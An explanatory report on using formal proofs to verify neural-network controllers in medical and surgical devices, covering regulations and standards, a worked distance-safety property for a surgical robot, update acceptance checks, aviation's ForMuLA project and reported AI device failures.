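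The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and these could include a shield that overrides unsafe commands. It requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it does not require a formal proof. The Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

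The international standard ISO 14971 sets out how manufacturers identify hazards, reduce the risks and check that each risk control works. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle and has stricter requirements where a software failure could cause serious injury or death. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots. Of these standards, only ISO/IEC 24029-2 is devoted to formal methods, which it applies to the robustness of neural networks.

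Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that ISO/IEC 24029, the automotive document ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in safety systems.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Position on formal proof |
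|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Not among the recommended validation methods, but alternatives allowed |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | Manufacturer proposes the checks, which could include a proof |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Requires verification, prescribes no method |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for regulated products start in August 2028 | Requires robustness, prescribes no method |
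| ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | Published standards | Require verification, leave the method open |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Published standard | Concerns the robot as a whole rather than the analysis of networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard, voluntary | Recommends formal methods and describes how to use them |

None of these texts requires a formal proof. A manufacturer that supplies one does so because it expects the proof to make a safety claim more convincing or an update easier to approve.

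### From a hazard to a proof

A proof fits naturally in the risk file, where the manufacturer records each hazard and how the risk is controlled. According to Fink and colleagues, the standards recommend a specification process in which a safety engineer derives a high-level requirement from the risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and an expert in formal methods writes the formula for the verifier. They usually have to repeat the process several times.

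Suppose a robot operates at the base of the skull, next to an artery that bone holds almost still. The hazard is a moving instrument tip near the artery, and the harm is a perforated artery wall. The safety engineer and the surgeons require that the tip always stay at least 2 mm from the artery.

The control engineer adds that the distance sensor may be wrong by 0.5 mm and that up to T = 0.5 seconds may pass between commands. A reading of m therefore means that the tip may be as close as m − 0.5. To stay 2 mm away, it may travel at most m − 2.5 before the next command. With the requested speed r and the contact force p as further inputs, the property is

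for all m in [0, 20], r in [−5, 5] and p in [0, 2]: f(m, r, p) ≤ max(0, m − 2.5)/0.5.

The formal methods expert splits this into two queries. The speed must be zero or less for readings up to 2.5 mm, and at most 2(m − 2.5) for higher readings. Both conditions are linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle them. The corrected toy controller, v = max(0, m − 2.5) − max(0, m − 4.5), satisfies both.

The risk file should then contain the two queries, the verifier's answers, any proof certificates, and a fingerprint that identifies the network file. It also needs evidence for every assumption:

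| Assumption | Evidence before release | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is wrong by at most 0.5 mm | Bench measurements with wet, bloody and smoky tissue models | Stop if the force sensor registers contact while the reading says the wall is further away |
| A new command arrives within 0.5 s | Timing tests on the real processor under heavy load | A separate timer stops the motors if a command is late |
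| The tip moves no faster than commanded | Motor tests with different tools and loads | Compare the commanded speed with the joint sensors |
| The artery stays still | Scans and measurements of similar patients | The surgeon confirms the position during the operation |
| Inputs stay within the verified ranges | Review of the sensors' limits | Hand control to the surgeon when an input leaves its range |

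Some of this evidence is easy to collect. A bench rig that takes ten distance readings a second collects three million in about 83 hours. If none is wrong by more than 0.5 mm, the 3/n rule supports an error rate below one in a million readings, provided the readings are independent and conditions on the bench resemble surgery. At ten readings a second, an error rate of one in a million would still produce a bad reading about every 28 hours of use. The file should describe how the system handles a bad reading, for example by having the controller ignore a single reading that differs sharply from its neighbours.

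ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider whether a risk control creates new risks. If the artery is already bleeding, the surgeon may need to press the instrument against it, which the proved property forbids. An override button would solve this problem, but the proof would not apply while the surgeon holds the button down. Engineers can verify that the override works as specified, but only surgeons working with the device can show whether they can find the button quickly enough in an emergency.

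### The same proof after every update

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the controller a year later on data from more operations. A change control plan could include the following acceptance check:

1. Fix the new network's weights and rescaling figures, and record their fingerprint.
2. Run the verifier on the same queries as before, using the version of the network that will run on the device.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, reject the update and add the counterexample to the test collection.
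4. If time runs out, reject the update until another verifier or a longer run settles the queries.
5. If the verifier proves the property, check the certificates and continue with the performance tests.

Suppose the retrained controller is v = max(0, m − 2.4) − max(0, m − 4.4). It behaves almost exactly like the old one, and a surgeon would probably notice no difference. The verifier rejects it because it still commands 0.1 mm/s at a reading of 2.5 mm. If the sensor reads 0.5 mm too high, the tip could then come within 1.9 mm of the artery. Changing the limit from 2 to 1.9 mm is a clinical decision that belongs in the risk analysis, even though the developers may be right that a tenth of a millimetre hardly matters. The plan should not let them change the limit just so that an update passes verification.

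A proof has an advantage over a statistical test when developers produce many candidate updates. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe networks and the developers try 20 unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sound verifier passes none, however many the developers try. The FDA is similarly concerned about manufacturers that adjust a model after seeing the test data.

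The check also needs a query to detect controllers that are too slow to be useful. Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, asked whether a network for a cooling tower could ever reach a certain range of fan speeds. Fink and colleagues explain that the engineers give the verifier the opposite claim, that no input leads to that range, and want a counterexample, which would show that the network can reach it. For the surgical controller, the claim could be that the tip never advances faster than 1 mm/s. If the verifier proves this, retraining has made the controller too slow to use.

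Rerunning the proof does not update the other evidence, so the manufacturer still has to show that the new network performs well for patients. If the update includes a new sensor, someone has to measure that sensor's errors. Raising the error limit from 0.5 mm to 0.7 mm would change the property being proved, and the plan should state in advance whether such a change requires a new application.

### Aviation's trial run

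Aviation regulators have studied this use of formal methods more directly. In April 2023 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results of a joint project called ForMuLA. They examined whether formal methods could help show that a learned component meets EASA's certification objectives for AI that assists people or works alongside them.

Their example was a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. The project used formal methods and statistical techniques to assess the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether the network behaved as intended. Intended behaviour might include never predicting a longer life for the bearing when vibration is stronger, a monotonicity property like the one for glucose and insulin.

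Cofer (2023), in slides from Collins, presented formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" with some of the objectives, meaning a way to show a regulator that a product meets them. Medical regulators could similarly state which claims about a device a proof may support and what must accompany the proof. Manufacturers would then have a clearer reason to pay for formal verification.

The example was a cautious choice because maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong output does not move anything in flight. People have far less time to notice a surgical controller's mistake. EASA also concluded that formal methods tools need further development before they can handle larger models. It passed the results to the MLEAP research project, which studied robustness, data quality and how well networks perform on new data. EASA expects the final MLEAP report to support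 its rulemaking on AI.

Public records make it hard to tell whether any approved medical device has relied on a proof about a neural network. The kidney, colon and vancomycin studies do not describe devices on the market. Manufacturers do not have to publish their risk files, and Lee and colleagues found that even the FDA's public summaries can leave out machine learning. Requiring the public summary to list the proved properties would make it easy to tell which devices relied on such proofs.

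### Could a proof have prevented the reported failures?

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share may be higher, since the reports often lack detail. They can also include duplicates, and the FDA warns that reports alone cannot establish what caused an incident.

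The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Two patients who had strokes after artery injuries are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The number of operations before and after the change is unknown, so the reports do not show that the failure rate rose.

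Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. According to a LinkedIn post by Acclarent, the learned software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Whether a proof could have helped depends on where the error arose, which the public reports do not establish:

- If the tracking hardware was wrong, or the scan did not line up with the patient's head, a proof about the network would have found nothing. Bench tests and checks during surgery are the right tools for this.
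- If the network outlined an artery in the wrong place, a proof of local robustness could have shown that the outline was unstable under small changes to the scan. If the outline was wrong but stable, the proof would have succeeded.
- If the planned path ran too close to a correctly outlined artery, a proof about the path planner could have ruled the error out. The property would require every point on the path to stay a certain distance from everything labelled as artery.

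One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Low accuracy would be a validation problem, and no proof about small changes to a scan could make up for it.

A report from June 2025 alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, labels structures wrongly and links them to the wrong body parts. The report mentions no injury, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. Sonio Detect is a diagnostic product, but surgical imaging could fail in the same way. Nobody has a formula for what a fetal thigh bone looks like, so a verifier cannot prove that the labels are right. It might prove that the network never reports two structures together if they cannot appear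 in the same view. Such a proof would rule out some mistakes, but not a swap of two plausible labels. Comparing the network's labels with experts' labels on many new images would find such errors more directly.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told reporters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed rather than to the AI.

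Of these three products, the heart monitor is the easiest to write a formal property for. A pause is a period without a heartbeat, and engineers can describe at least the clearest cases numerically. Suppose a network receives three seconds of signal at 128 samples a second, or 384 numbers. The property could require the network to report a pause whenever every sample lies within a narrow band around zero, and a verifier could try to prove this for all such signals. But electrical noise may push the signal outside the band during a real pause, and irregular rhythms are much harder to describe. The display problems lie outside the network.

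The same investigation cites a study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These early recalls suggest that many problems appear as soon as ordinary hospitals start using a device on their patients. Formal proof is weakest against such problems, because an engineer has to think of a problem before a verifier can check for it.

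### Cost, expertise and false reassurance

Manufacturers may object to the cost of proofs. For small controllers, the computing is cheap, as the ACAS Xu results suggest, and most of the expense is the labor of writing the properties, building the plant model and measuring the sensors. A manufacturer has to do some of this work anyway to complete its risk file, and the cost is easier to justify when the same queries can be reused for years of updates. But a shield is usually cheaper to verify than the network, and if a device's errors cause little harm, it may not be worth formally verifying either one.

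A shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Fink and colleagues note that control, process and safety engineers may not be familiar with formal methods, and that differences in professional language often cause misunderstandings. Regulators are short of experts too. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one important unit had left after the government cuts of early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. An FDA spokesperson said the agency continues to recruit and applies the same rigorous standards as before.

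Proof certificates could reduce reviewers' work, but they do not help reviewers judge whether the right property was proved. Standards bodies could help by publishing properties for common types of device, such as insulin pumps or instruments with a forbidden zone. Surgeons, safety engineers and formal methods experts would then have to agree on each formula only once, and each manufacturer would supply its own limits and error measurements. Fink and colleagues hope for tools that safety and control engineers can use directly, like those that NASA and the European Space Agency have for similar purposes.

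The most serious objection is that a proof may make people trust a device more than they should. A hospital that reads "formally verified" in a brochure may take it to mean "safe", when the manufacturer has proved only that the device obeys a speed limit. Manufacturers also have an incentive to prove whatever is easiest, even if that leaves out the dangerous behaviour. This risk is greater because clinical evidence is often limited already. Tuoi Tre News reports that most AI-enabled devices in the US do not have to be tested on patients, since their makers can point to similar devices that the FDA has already authorised. If regulators accepted proofs in place of the remaining clinical studies, patients could be worse off.

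Regulators can limit this risk by starting from the list of hazards and asking what evidence covers each one, so that an easy proof does not hide a lack of evidence elsewhere. They can also insist that manufacturers word their claims precisely. The FDA's draft guidance includes an example of a model card, a short public description of a model and its performance. A manufacturer could add an entry such as "proved: no forward motion at distance readings of 2.5 mm or less; assumes a sensor error of at most 0.5 mm; does not apply during manual override". Surgeons may not read the card, but a manufacturer could use a usability evaluation, which the FDA already recommends for some devices, to check whether they know when the guarantee stops applying.
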